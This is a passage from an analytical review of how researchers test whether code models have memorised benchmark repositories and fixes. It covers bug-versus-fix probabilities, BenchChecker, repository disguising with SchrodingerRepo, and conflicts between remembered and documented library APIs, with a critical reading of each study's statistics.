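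The choice between average and minimum token probability can change whether a bug or its fix scores higher. Suppose the bug's four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the fix's four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The bug has the higher average (0.70 versus 0.55), but the fix has the higher minimum (0.2 versus 0.1).

The table shows how often StarCoder2-7B preferred the fix. The geometric mean of *n* probabilities is the *n*th root of their product.

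| Seen in training | By arithmetic mean | By geometric mean | By minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 60% | 62% | 68% |
| Both versions | 49% | 51% | 73% |
| Neither version | 54% | 57% | 76% |
| Only the bug | 38% | 44% | 78% |

On both averages, the model tends to prefer whichever version it has seen. The gap of around 20 points between the first and last rows is far larger than chance would produce with 1,109 pairs in each.

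The minimum favours the fix in every group, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that it captures something fundamental about correctness. But it favours the fix most when the model has seen only the bug, which neither memory nor skill would predict. Length may explain some of this, because a longer line has more chances to contain an unlikely token. The fix was the longer version in 59% of the pairs where the search found only the fix, and in 48% where it found only the bug. Ties may also matter. A bug and its fix often begin with the same tokens, and they tie if the least likely token is one of these. The published percentages include no separate share for ties, so counting ties in the fix's favour would inflate the result in all four groups.

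Exposure to the fix made little difference for some kinds of bug. When the fix changed a unary operator, such as the `!` that reverses a condition in Java, Mellum-4B preferred the buggy version in 18 of 23 pairs, even though it had seen only the fixed version.

### What the models wrote

The researchers also had each model continue the code five times from the point just before the bug, and counted only exact matches with the buggy or fixed version. In every exposure group, the models wrote the buggy line far more often than the fixed one. StarCoder2-7B reproduced bugs most often when it had seen only the buggy version, about as often when it had seen both versions, and least often when it had seen neither. Seeing only the fix made StarCoder2-7B modestly more likely to write it, but made SmolLM3 hardly more likely to do so. Most of SmolLM3's continuations matched neither version.

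A model evidently doesn't need to have seen a bug to write it. A programmer made the same mistake after the same preceding lines, and it got past any tests and reviews, so it is probably a natural way to continue the code. The preceding lines may also allow several reasonable continuations, and the right one may depend on something the developers only found out later.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues see a conflict between these results and the probabilities. They say the model "knows" that the fix should be more probable, but random sampling can still produce the bug. A simpler explanation exists, at least for the minimum. A model writes one token at a time, so under plain sampling the chance of writing a whole line is the product of its token probabilities. In the example above, the product is 0.073 for the bug and 0.032 for the fix, so the model would write the bug more than twice as often, even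 though the fix has the higher minimum.

The preference figures also count every pair equally, even if both lines are very unlikely, while the output figures reflect only lines likely enough to appear in five attempts. A model can therefore rate the better practice higher by a reasonable measure and still usually write the worse one, so its output is the better guide to what code it will produce.

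The differences between exposure groups are the study's best evidence that memory matters, but they could have another cause. The bugs that the models had seen without their fixes had survived for 14,152 commits on average, three times as long as the bugs in the unseen pairs. A mistake that developers overlook for so long probably looks right, and a model might often write it without having seen it. Comparing pairs with similar lifetimes would show how much of the difference remains.

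### Inferring exposure from a model's answers

The training data of most leading models is closed, so outsiders can't search it. *BenchChecker* describes a tool that uses only a model's text output to try to infer whether its training data included a particular repository.

The tool looks for words that a model would struggle to produce unless it had seen the project. The words must come from patterns that the project repeats, because models remember repeated text better. They must also be rare in other repositories and hard for a small reference model to predict from the code before them. The tool gives the tested model that preceding code and counts a hit if any of its answers reproduces the exact word. A model that had never seen the repository would still guess some words, with a probability of *P*₀ for each. The chance that guessing alone produces at least *k* hits in *n* attempts is

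*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *P*₀^*i* · (1 − *P*₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

A small *p* is evidence that the model has seen the repository. In practice, the tool also gives more weight to hits on rarer and less predictable words. In the researchers' tuning, the best value of *P*₀ was about 0.08 for Python and 0.2 for Java, which is more repetitive. With 50 words and *P*₀ = 0.08, guessing produces four hits on average, and ten or more only 0.6% of the time. If the true value were 0.2, guessing would produce ten hits on average, so setting *P*₀ too low can make guesses look like evidence that the model has seen the code. The formula also treats the attempts as independent, although code from the same project tends to be alike. The tool removes near-duplicates to reduce this problem.

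A second stage compares the code, and in unclear cases runs the tests, to check whether a benchmark's fix was still in the public repository at the model's cut-off. This stage never queries the model, so a "contaminated" label means that the model probably had a chance to learn the fix, whether or not it memorized it.

To validate the tool, the researchers used StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2 and treated The Stack v2 as the training data for all three. For unseen code, they used popular repositories created after the dataset ends in September 2023. But the StarCoder and CodeGen2 papers came out in May 2023, before the dataset was complete, so only StarCoder2 provides a reliable test. For StarCoder2, the first stage wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen repositories as seen in the SWE-bench Verified test and 30% in a test built on Java bugs from Multi-SWE-bench. Across the validation, 90.3%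 of false positives came from new repositories that reused older code, which the models may have seen in training.

The researchers also compared models' benchmark scores with and without the contaminated tasks. The best Claude 4 entry on SWE-bench Verified passed 76.8% of all 500 tasks but only 70.1% of the 174 that the tool considered clean. The clean tasks are harder. People had judged that 14% of them would take one to four hours, compared with 8% of the whole benchmark. Weighting the clean results to match the benchmark's mix of difficulty raises the score to 73.9%, so difficulty explains more than half of the drop. *BenchChecker* reports the largest effect of contamination on these longer tasks, where the top ten entries lost more than 20% of their pass rate. The Claude entry passed 6 of the 25 clean tasks of this length and 8 of the 17 contaminated ones, a difference that could easily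 be due to chance.

### Repositories newer than the model

A date split, which tests a model only on code newer than its training cut-off, is much simpler. To check how well this works, *BenchChecker* applies its repository test to 580 repositories from RepoBench, the code-completion benchmark. They were created between 6 October and 31 December 2023, a period that has little overlap with the reported training periods of the three models tested. At *p* < 0.05, the test flagged 78 repositories for Code Llama 34B, 82 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and 68 for GPT-4o. *BenchChecker* reports strong signs of memorisation in about 15% of repositories, but these counts amount to 12% to 14%.

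Meta released Code Llama in August 2023, before any of these repositories existed, so training on them can't explain its 78 flags. Outsiders can't check the reported training cut-offs, but the other two models have similar numbers of flags, so a wrong cut-off isn't needed to explain theirs either.

Reused code is a better explanation. One repository that the tool flagged for all three models, `xuechengzaixian`, combines several Java teaching projects. A project with the same name and similar content has been on GitHub since 2018, so a repository's creation date is a poor guide to the age of its code.

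Some of the flags are probably false positives. Even if the test works perfectly, a threshold of 0.05 allows up to 29 of 580 unseen repositories to be flagged through guessing. That leaves roughly 40 to 50 flags per model to be explained by reused code, and fewer if *P*₀ was too low or the attempts were not independent.

The models also completed lines correctly up to 60% more often in the flagged repositories. *BenchChecker* presents this as evidence that having seen a repository raises the score, but the two measurements are not independent. The tool flags a repository when the model predicts rare words in it, and a project with predictable words will probably have predictable lines too.

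A date split can rule out memory of a particular piece of code if the cut-off is correct and nobody copied the code from an older source. Researchers need to check for copies as well as dates, including in control sets like the post-release set in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Even then, the model may be familiar with the project, and newer tasks may differ from older ones in more than their dates, as Liang and colleagues' tasks did.

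### Popularity as a substitute

Researchers who can't see a model's training data and have no newer tasks to test it on sometimes estimate exposure from a project's popularity, assuming that popular code appears more often in training data. Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) did this in *The Recall Trap* to check an experiment on SWE-bench Verified in which models had to fix bugs using only 12 snippets from the repository. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 39.2% of the bugs when every snippet had to come from a different file, and 46.8% when several could come from the same one. Seeing more of a file might have helped the model remember the published fix. If so, the gain should be larger in better-known projects.

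The gain from the snippets was not clearly larger for more popular projects. Across the benchmark's 12 repositories, the rank correlation between a project's GitHub stars and its gain was about 0.12. Astropy, with about 4,000 stars, gained 9 points, and scikit-learn, with about 60,000, gained 10. Because this correlation concerns only the effect of the snippets, it doesn't show whether models do better on popular projects in general.

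Adkins and Trapaidze call the result "a check, not a proof", because all 12 projects are popular and models may have memorised parts of every one. With only 12 projects, an observed correlation of 0.12 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.65. A project's star count is a poor guide to what a model has memorised. Astropy has few stars compared with the other projects in this benchmark, yet Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced lines of its code word for word in OpenAI's audit.

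### From exposure to cause

Exposure tests are most conclusive when they find no exposure. If a model's training data contained neither a fix nor any copy or description of it, the model can't have memorised it. This condition is hard to meet because a release note can be enough to expose the model to the fix, as may have happened with `edit_only`. BenchChecker doesn't look for such text.

A positive result is less conclusive. Code gets into training data partly because it is old, public and widely copied, and such code is often easier to predict or repair anyway. A model might therefore do better on code it has seen even if it remembers none of it. To rule this out, researchers would have to choose at random which fixes a model sees. They could train two copies of a model on the same data, except for a random half of the fixes left out of one copy's training, and test both on the same bugs.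 Any consistent difference on the omitted fixes would come from having seen them. This is too expensive to be practical for the largest models, and only the companies that build them could do it.

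## Disguising a familiar repository

Outsiders can't remove a fix from a model's training data, but they can change the wording or names in a task. If the task stays equally hard in every other way, these changes should hurt a model that relies on remembered text more than one that works from the code itself.

### Small changes to a single input

Djiré and colleagues used the simplest version of this method on eight open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters and 19 sets of programming tasks. For tasks described in words, the language model BART wrote five paraphrases, which the researchers sorted by distance from the original. For tasks that start from existing code, they gave random names to more and more of the variables. Each model answered every version three times.

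Let *m*₀ be the model's average performance on the original input and *m*₁ to *m*₅ its performance on the altered versions, from the mildest change to the strongest. Then

sensitivity = max(*m*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ₊₁), for *j* from 0 to 4,

which is the largest drop between two successive versions. (The formula printed in the paper builds *m* from the distance to a correct answer, which would rise as performance fell. The paper's algorithm subtracts performance scores, as here.)

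Suppose one model scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.30 on the six versions. Its largest drop is from 0.86 to 0.31, so its sensitivity is 0.55. Another model scores 0.90, 0.78, 0.66, 0.54, 0.42 and 0.30. It loses as much in total, but in equal steps, so its sensitivity is 0.12. Djiré and colleagues use the largest drop because they expect memory to fail suddenly once the input no longer matches, and a more general skill to fade gradually.

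Most models scored below 0.4 on tasks that ask for new code. StarCoder was the exception, with about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. Memory is a reasonable explanation, since Djiré and colleagues list APPS among StarCoder's training data. But they also list CodeContests, another of their test sets, and StarCoder's score there did not stand out, so exposure to a benchmark evidently doesn't always produce a high score.

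The Defects4J result is more surprising. This set of 854 bugs from Java projects has been public since 2014, and researchers often suspect that models have seen it. Yet its scores were between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for the other bug-fixing benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have learned to repair such bugs in general. But they caution that a model trained on many copies of the same item may tolerate small changes to it without having learned anything that applies to less similar items.

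A high sensitivity score is also ambiguous, because it may reflect the knowledge gaps that Djiré and colleagues warn about. A model that only partly understands a problem may solve it under one wording and fail under another. This likely happened in their own results, where sensitivity was higher for writing tests (0.4 to 0.7) than for writing code (0.2 to 0.4), a difference they attribute to the difficulty of the task. They therefore explain high scores by memory for StarCoder on APPS and by difficulty for test writing, but the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

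Chance also raises the score, because the formula takes the largest of five differences. If each answer either passed or failed, and a model passed half the time regardless of wording, its expected sensitivity would be about 0.5. The low randomness setting in this study should reduce the problem, but three answers per version are too few to eliminate it. A model that fails every version gets zero, the best possible score.

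### How to disguise a whole project

A repository offers many more cues than a single problem, and someone who renames a class in one file has to rename it everywhere. Chen and colleagues built a tool called SchrodingerRepo to disguise repositories and applied it to SWE-bench Verified. It changes four things, separately or together.

Disguising a repository starts with the issue. One language model rewrites it, changing the order and phrasing and dropping incidental details. Another checks for missing requirements and restores them. An engineer then reads the result.

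Next, a program renames the project's own classes, functions, modules and module-level variables. It finds them by parsing the code, and leaves Python's built-in names and those of outside libraries alone. It splits each name into words and gives every word a fixed replacement. If `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and every other project name that contains `Query` now contains `Ledger`. Capital letters and underscores stay where they were, so the new names still look like ordinary Python.

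The files on disk keep their old names. A translator between the agent and the repository replaces old names with new ones in everything the agent sees, including the issue and the output of its commands. When the agent types a command, the translator changes the new names back before it runs.

The tool also reorders the functions and classes within a file, and the methods within a class. Python runs a file from top to bottom, so some definitions must come before others, as when a class inherits from another class in the same file. The tool builds a graph of these dependencies and picks a random order that satisfies them.

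Finally, an agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it looks substantially different but behaves the same, including the bug. Doing this for a whole repository would cost too much, so Chen and colleagues rewrite only the code the reference fix concerns and reorder only the files the fix changes.

They made three disguised versions of every task, using different random choices, and averaged the results.

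### Making sure the bug is still there

A rewrite might accidentally fix the bug, which would credit the model with a success it didn't earn, or break something else and cause an unfair failure. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the project's tests on every reordered or rewritten version and kept it only if the tests that passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed.

Renaming leaves the code on disk untouched, so these tests have nothing to detect. The risk is that the translator might garble a command. To limit this, it changes only the parts of a command that contain names or code, and it translates back only names it has already used in the same session. When the agent finishes, the software compares the final files with the originals and submits the difference, so the benchmark's usual tests can be run on it.

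Reviewers also inspected 100 random tasks for each kind of change and confirmed that both versions described the same bug and gave equivalent information. They could probably judge well whether the bug was the same. It is harder to judge by inspection whether a reader learns as much from `LedgerSuite` as from `QuerySet`, and this matters a good deal.

### Pass rates under the disguise

Chen and colleagues tested four models with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that gives the model a command line, and allowed up to 250 actions per task. The table compares the original repositories with versions that combine all four changes.

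| Model | Pass rate, original | Pass rate, disguised | Drop in points | Actions, original | Actions, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 51.0 | 92.4 |

Gemini's row is not comparable with the others because, to save money, the researchers ran Gemini on only 300 of the 500 tasks, choosing those with the strongest evidence of leakage in their recall experiment. If memory matters, disguising the repository should lower scores most on these tasks. The models run on the full benchmark dropped by 6.0 to 11.2 points.

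None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) puts the top three above 96% with the same scaffold. These results can't show whether disguising a repository would lower such a model's score more, because more of the score comes from memory, or less, because the model reads well enough to see through the disguise.

For three models, Chen and colleagues also measured each change on its own. The table gives the drop in points.

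| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded issue | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| New names and paths | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Reordered definitions | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Rewritten code | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| All four | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

Renaming causes most of the drop in performance, and for DeepSeek it causes all of it. But the new names cover the entire project, while reordering and rewriting affect only a small part of it, so a repository with every file rewritten might have been much harder. The reworded issue also keeps the most useful cues. A model that associates `QuerySet` with a certain file can still do so when the sentence around the word has changed.

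### More searching for the same repair

Agents in the disguised repositories took between 62% and 116% more actions. Chen and colleagues sorted the actions into moving around the project, searching, reading, running small experiments, editing and testing. The first four groups, which together make up exploration, accounted for 83.6% of the additional actions for DeepSeek and 81.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agents could no longer go straight to the fault and had to learn how the project was laid out.

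The breakdown fits this account but supports it less than it seems to, because it covers only the additional actions. If agents already spend about four-fifths of an ordinary run exploring, runs that simply got longer would show the same breakdown. The two models explored in different ways. GPT-5.4-mini's extra actions were mostly reading (41.8%) and searching (33.1%), while DeepSeek's largest share was running bits of code to see what happened (31.4%).

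One Django issue illustrates the difference. Django automatically adds a method called `get_FOO_display()` for each field with a fixed set of choices, where FOO is the field's name. The bug was that this method overwrote any user-written method of the same name. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` under `django/db/models/` and immediately found the two relevant files. It saw that Django installed the method without checking whether one already existed, and it added the check, completing the run in 37 actions.

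In the disguised repository, the relevant file was `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py` and the method was `render_FOO_label()`. The agent listed all the Python files, looked through the folders, and searched both the code and the tests. After finding the right place, it still inspected other code, configuration files and a small reproduction of the fault. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions.

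Chen and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so its size is not typical. It also suggests that part of the agent's extra work went into reconciling two sets of names, which a developer new to an ordinary project never has to do. They report that the agent searched for methods related to "display" and later tried to confirm that the new names corresponded to the original display behaviour. An agent that had seen only the new vocabulary would have had no old behaviour to match, so this one either recognised Django despite the disguise or saw some of the old wording.

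The disguise had a smaller effect on how well the models answered questions about code. Peng and colleagues' SWE-QA benchmark has 720 questions on 15 repositories. Chen and colleagues used the 144 questions on Conan, Reflex and Streamlink, the three projects that don't come from SWE-bench. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 70.35 to 65.71 out of 100, and the new names caused nearly all of the drop. DeepSeek's score fell only slightly, from 72.97 to 72.42. (The paper's conclusion gives DeepSeek's drop as 0.75, but the scores in its results differ by 0.55.) DeepSeek still took 43% more actions with the disguise, and GPT-5.4-mini took 18% more.

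One would expect a smaller effect here because models have probably seen less of these three projects than of Django. The judge also awards 60 of the 100 points for relevance, clarity and coherence, and an answer can earn those even if the agent has misunderstood the code.

### Unfamiliar names or unhelpful ones?

Renaming can prevent a model from using its memory of a repository. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) asked models from seven families to move a program to a new version of Pydantic, a Python library that checks data, without showing them the repository. In 32 of 36 trials, the models passed the same 53 of 79 tests. When the researchers renamed everything in the library, 66 of 70 trials passed the same 24 tests. The 29 tests no longer passed depended on knowing Pydantic's real names, which skill couldn't replace because the models had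 nothing to read.

Memory is only one possible explanation for why agents do worse in a disguised repository. They also read the code, and the new names may be less informative. Any programmer can tell from the name `QuerySet` that the class has to do with database queries, while `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, measured how much models depend on the information in names. They asked GPT-4o to summarise Python classes, including one that implements the game Minesweeper. It identified the game from the code with its original names, but after the names were replaced it described the code line by line without identifying the program's purpose. Across all the classes, its score fell from 87.3 to 58.7. On solutions to programming contests, where variables usually have names like `n` and `s`, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Renaming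 therefore did less harm where the original names carried little information. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) fits this pattern, since it found that models still recognise most implementations of standard algorithms after random renaming.

Le and colleagues also found direct evidence that models answer from memory. They gave models a program and an input and asked for the output, then changed the input so that the correct output was different. GPT-4o still gave the old output for 13 of the contest programs. That number fell to 5 when the names were made of nearly identical characters, and to 2 when the names were misleading (a function that adds numbers might become `compute_max`). Familiar names seem to help the model recall old answers.

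But this memory contributed little to the scores. On the unchanged inputs, misleading names lowered GPT-4o's pass rate on the contest programs only from 82.9% to 82.3%, even though they removed most signs of recall. The nearly identical names removed fewer of those signs but lowered the pass rate to 68.7%. Names that are hard to tell apart make code hard to follow, which explains the larger drop better than lost memory does. So a lower score after renaming is poor evidence of memory unless the new names are as easy to use as the old ones.

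A lower pass rate with more exploration isn't distinctive of lost familiarity either. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made other behaviour-preserving changes to SWE-bench Verified. They routed imports through a chain of four extra files, renamed the file with the bug and placed similar-looking fakes beside it, and moved constants into separate data files. The average pass rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning about how files relate, without appealing to memory. Their changes would slow down a person too. Chen and colleagues observed the same pattern and attributed it to lost familiarity, so they needed a control to show that their disguise doesn't make the work harder in itself.

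### The control with 110 newer issues

For the control, Chen and colleagues used 110 issues from the March 2026 batch of SWE-rebench, all created after GPT-5.4-mini was released. The model can't have memorised fixes for these issues unless the code came from an older source. If the disguise itself makes tasks harder, the pass rate should fall here too. It stayed at 17.27%, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder.

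The unchanged figure is less decisive than it looks, because 17.27% of 110 tasks is only 19. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 11.2 of its 46.8 points, or 24% of its successes. If the disguise reduced successes on new issues by the same proportion, the model would lose four or five tasks. Critics of the disguise could attribute only half of the drop to poor names, and the expected loss would then be just over two tasks.

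Agents don't solve exactly the same tasks each time they run, so random variation could easily hide a loss of two. When Mohammadi and colleagues repeated some of their own trials, 4.8% of the outcomes changed. At that rate, about five of the 110 tasks would change between two identical runs, some in each direction, so even a loss of four or five might go unnoticed. The control still rules out a full 11-point drop fairly well, since that would have eliminated 12 of the 19 successes.

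The model also failed on more than four-fifths of the new issues, so the 19 it solved were probably the easy ones, where an agent can find the fault whatever the names are. A disguise should lower the pass rate most on tasks that the model can only just solve, and SWE-bench Verified, with a pass rate near 50%, has many more of those. DeepSeek would have been a better model for the control because it solves more tasks, so chance would affect the result less.

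The issues were new, but GPT-5.4-mini may have known some of their repositories from training. If so, the disguise removed its familiarity with those repositories without hurting its performance, and the drop on SWE-bench Verified would have to come from memory of particular issues and fixes. Chen and colleagues interpret the drop more broadly, as dependence on familiar names and layouts. The control can't distinguish between these two explanations.

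The number of actions is a better control than the pass rate because every task contributes to it, not just the 19 successes. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by 76% on SWE-bench Verified, but by only 8% on the newer issues, from 15.8 to 17.1. If the new names or the translator had simply made the work harder, the agent should have needed many more actions on the newer issues too. Chen and colleagues add that the increase was larger in older and more widely used repositories, which also points to familiarity, but they give no figures.

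This comparison is imperfect because the newer issues were harder from the start, and a disguise does less harm to an agent that would struggle anyway. Still, a ninefold difference is hard to explain unless familiarity played some part, so the extra actions on SWE-bench Verified are the study's best evidence that the models knew these repositories. It remains unclear how much of the drop in pass rate is also due to familiarity.

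Chen and colleagues could narrow down the cause of the drop with data they already have. In their recall experiment, they graded how much the models remembered of each task in SWE-bench Verified. If the drop is due to memory, it should be concentrated in the tasks the models remembered best, and the disguise should barely affect tasks with no sign of recall. Both groups come from the same repositories and would get the same kind of new names. They ran Gemini on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its results can't be used for this comparison. For the other three models, they report only the average over all 500 tasks.

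### Counting the cost as well as the successes

Whatever caused the drop, the models kept most of their ability. In disguised repositories, DeepSeek solved 92% as many tasks as before, GPT-5.1 81% and GPT-5.4-mini 76%. These models did not depend on Django's real names to repair it. But the tasks took them considerably more work, which the pass rate doesn't measure.

One measure of token use is the number of input tokens per solved task, which is the average per attempted task divided by the pass rate.

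| Model | Input tokens per solved task, original | Disguised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.40 million | 1.29 million | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.14 million | 0.66 million | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 1.44 million | 5.54 million | 3.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 2.01 million | 6.37 million | 3.2 |

The disguise affected DeepSeek's pass rate the least, but its effect on DeepSeek's cost was in the same range as for the other models. Chen and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek kept its pass rate because it explored so much, while GPT-5.4-mini explored less and lost more. With so few models, this explanation is only plausible, and DeepSeek was also the strongest of them to begin with.

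The number of actions is a fairer measure of the additional work than input tokens, which exaggerate it because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each action adds about the same amount of text, doubling the actions roughly quadruples the input tokens. GPT-5.1 took 1.62 times as many actions in the disguised repositories and used 2.6 times as many input tokens, almost exactly 1.62 squared. The bill grows more slowly than the token count because providers charge much less for text the model has already processed.

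Token and tool-call counts are a poor basis for comparing different agents. Mohammadi and colleagues ran six combinations of model and scaffold on tasks of three sizes, and all 144 runs passed every test. But the total input ranged from about 294,000 to 3.75 million tokens, nearly a 13-fold difference, and the number of tool calls ranged from 5 to 79. Such differences reflect how an agent works rather than what it remembers, so these counts can indicate familiarity only when the same agent does the same task in both versions of a repository.

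The limit on actions also connects the two measures. The Django run succeeded after 217 actions, within the limit of 250. With a limit of 200, it would have counted as a failure, and the pass rate would have been lower even though the agent's knowledge and skill were the same. The agent might also have completed some of the failed repairs in the disguised repositories if it had been allowed more actions.

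## When the supplied code or documentation contradicts what the model remembers

Disguising a repository hides the cues that would help a model recall it. Researchers can also leave the cues in place and give the model code or documentation that contradicts what it remembers. When memory and context call for different code, the output usually shows which one the model followed.

The neural-network library PyTorch has a function that finds the matrix X for which AX comes as close as possible to a matrix B. Programmers used to write

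`X, _ = torch.lstsq(B, A)`

and now write

`X = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution`

According to PyTorch's documentation for `torch.lstsq`, the newer `torch.linalg.lstsq` takes its arguments in reverse order and returns different information. Suppose a model remembers only the old call and is given the new documentation. It relied on memory if it writes `torch.lstsq(B, A)`, and on the documentation if it writes `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B).solution`. It may also write `torch.linalg.lstsq(B, A).solution`, which combines the new name with the old argument order. If A is a 5×3 matrix and B is 5×2, this line runs without an error but solves the wrong problem.

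The inference only works if the model didn't learn the new call during training. PyTorch's developers made this change in 2021, so most current models were probably trained on both versions. A good test needs an invented or very recent change, and preferably a record of what the model writes with no context.

### Contradicting the model's own answer

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) first ask a model a question and record its answer. They then use a template to turn the question and answer into a statement that contradicts the answer, and give the model this statement along with the question. They classify the new answer as parametric if it follows memory, conflicting if it follows the statement, and other if it does neither. These labels describe where an answer came from and don't measure whether it is correct.

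The coding questions came from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short Python problems. If a model's solution used `sorted`, for example, the statement might be that Python had removed `sorted`, or had replaced it with an identical function called `new_sorted`. Other statements removed an operator, such as `+`. The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the statement, with a separate column for answers that used both the old name and the new one.

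| Model | Function removed | Operator removed | Function renamed | Function renamed, both names used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 billion | 15.6 | 8.1 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| 8 billion | 17.4 | 10.6 | 25.7 | 13.8 |

Most answers followed memory, even when the only change was a new name. The larger models followed the statement more often in these results, although Bae and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on memory. Their conclusion does fit their questions about capital cities, where the smallest model accepted a false capital 47.7% of the time and the largest 0.5%. Yet the largest model accepted a false winner of an Olympic event 76.7% of the time, presumably because it had memorized the real winners less well. How often a model follows the context therefore depends heavily on how well it has memorized the old answer.

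The low rates for code may have other causes too. A model told that `sorted` has been removed has to write its own sorting code, which a small model may be unable to do even if it accepts the announcement. The claim that Python has dropped `+` is so implausible that ignoring it is reasonable. The rates are also biased upward, because any program without the removed function counts as following the statement, and almost any added sentence in a prompt can change the program a model writes.

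Bae and colleagues suggest that naming a replacement may do more harm than good, since a smaller share of the answers that followed the statement passed the tests when a replacement was named. For the largest model, however, 14.1% of all answers both followed the statement and passed, whether or not a replacement was named. Naming one led the model to follow the statement more often, but the additional answers failed the tests.

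### Signs of a conflict inside the model

A model that writes the old call may have missed the announcement, or it may have registered it and written the old call anyway. To investigate, Bae and colleagues examined the models' activations, which are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations *h* from one layer and estimates

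P(conflict) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* and *b* are learned numbers and σ converts the result to a probability. They trained it on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest.

For code, the probes were nearly 100% accurate in most layers of all three models. The 80.65% in the paper's abstract comes from a harder test, in which a probe trained on the factual questions had to recognise conflicts in code. It reached that accuracy at one of the 32 layers in the largest model, and at most of the others it did no better than chance. This is some evidence of a general signal for conflict, but only in a few layers of the largest model.

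The probe seems to detect whether the prompt contains a contradiction, although Bae and colleagues say that it distinguishes answers based on memory from answers based on context. Their code data consists of 234 prompts with a conflict and 234 without, and many of the transfer scores are exactly 50.00%, which is what a probe gets on such a set if it gives every prompt the same label. Detecting a contradiction is an easier task, because a probe might do it by recognising phrases such as "deprecated and removed". A good control would be to announce the removal of a function that the model would not have used anyway.

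Steering tests whether the signal affects the answer. Let *u* be the average activations for prompts with a conflict, *v* the average for ordinary prompts, and θ the probe's direction *w*, scaled to length 1. The steering vector is the part of the difference that lies in the probe's direction,

*s* = ((*u* − *v*) · θ) θ,

and the researchers add it to the activations or subtract it while the model writes. Using a vector from the factual questions, they turned 25.0% of the largest model's code answers that hadn't followed memory into answers that did. In the opposite direction, they turned 9.2% toward the context. With 100 prompts, these rates correspond to 6 of 24 answers and 8 of 87. The combined rate is 12.6%, which the abstract presents as an improvement over a random baseline, although the table of results contains no such baseline.

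The answers alone can't show whether the models overlooked the announcements, but the probe results make that unlikely. The steering result suggests that the direction has some influence on the choice. However, pushing the activations in any direction might change a few answers, so this result needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

### Recent changes in real libraries

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 270 real changes to eight Python libraries, including NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch, in versions released after December 2023. The developers had deprecated a function and recommended another in 45 cases, changed a function's name, parameters or return type in 128, and added a new function in 97. The 11 models came from the DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini families, and their training data ended before the new versions came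 out. All are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Each model had to write a short program demonstrating the new interface. In one condition it received only a brief description of the change. In another it also received the function's full documentation, including its parameters and any examples. GPT-5 mini judged whether the program had at least partly adopted the new interface. The researchers then ran the programs that passed this check, using the library version that introduced the change.

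With the description alone, the models adopted the change in 74.64% of cases on average, and 42.55% of those programs ran. With documentation, they adopted it in 92.87% of cases, and 66.36% of those programs ran. The last three columns of the table show the share of all attempts that both adopted the change and ran, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Kind of change | Adopted, description only | Adopted, with documentation | Adopted and ran, description only | Adopted and ran, with documentation | Adopted and ran, with documentation and reflection |
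|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated function | 59% | 95% | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Modified function | 77% | 87% | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| New function | 88% | 97% | 33% | 61% | 73% |

Modified functions were the hardest once the models had documentation. Ashik and colleagues think this is because a small change to a familiar function conflicts most directly with memory. The table's order fits that explanation, since a new function has no old version to remember, and the models probably already knew many of the recommended replacements for deprecated functions.

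For the last column, the prompt told the model to reason before writing its program and then to check it. The model had to confirm that the old function was absent, that the new one had all its required parameters, that no arguments were invented and that the code was valid. If any check failed, it had to start again. The average share of adopting programs that ran rose from 66.4% to about 73.9%, a gain of 7.5 points (the 11% improvement in the abstract is relative). Checking added about 6 of those points, and reasoning beforehand added the rest.

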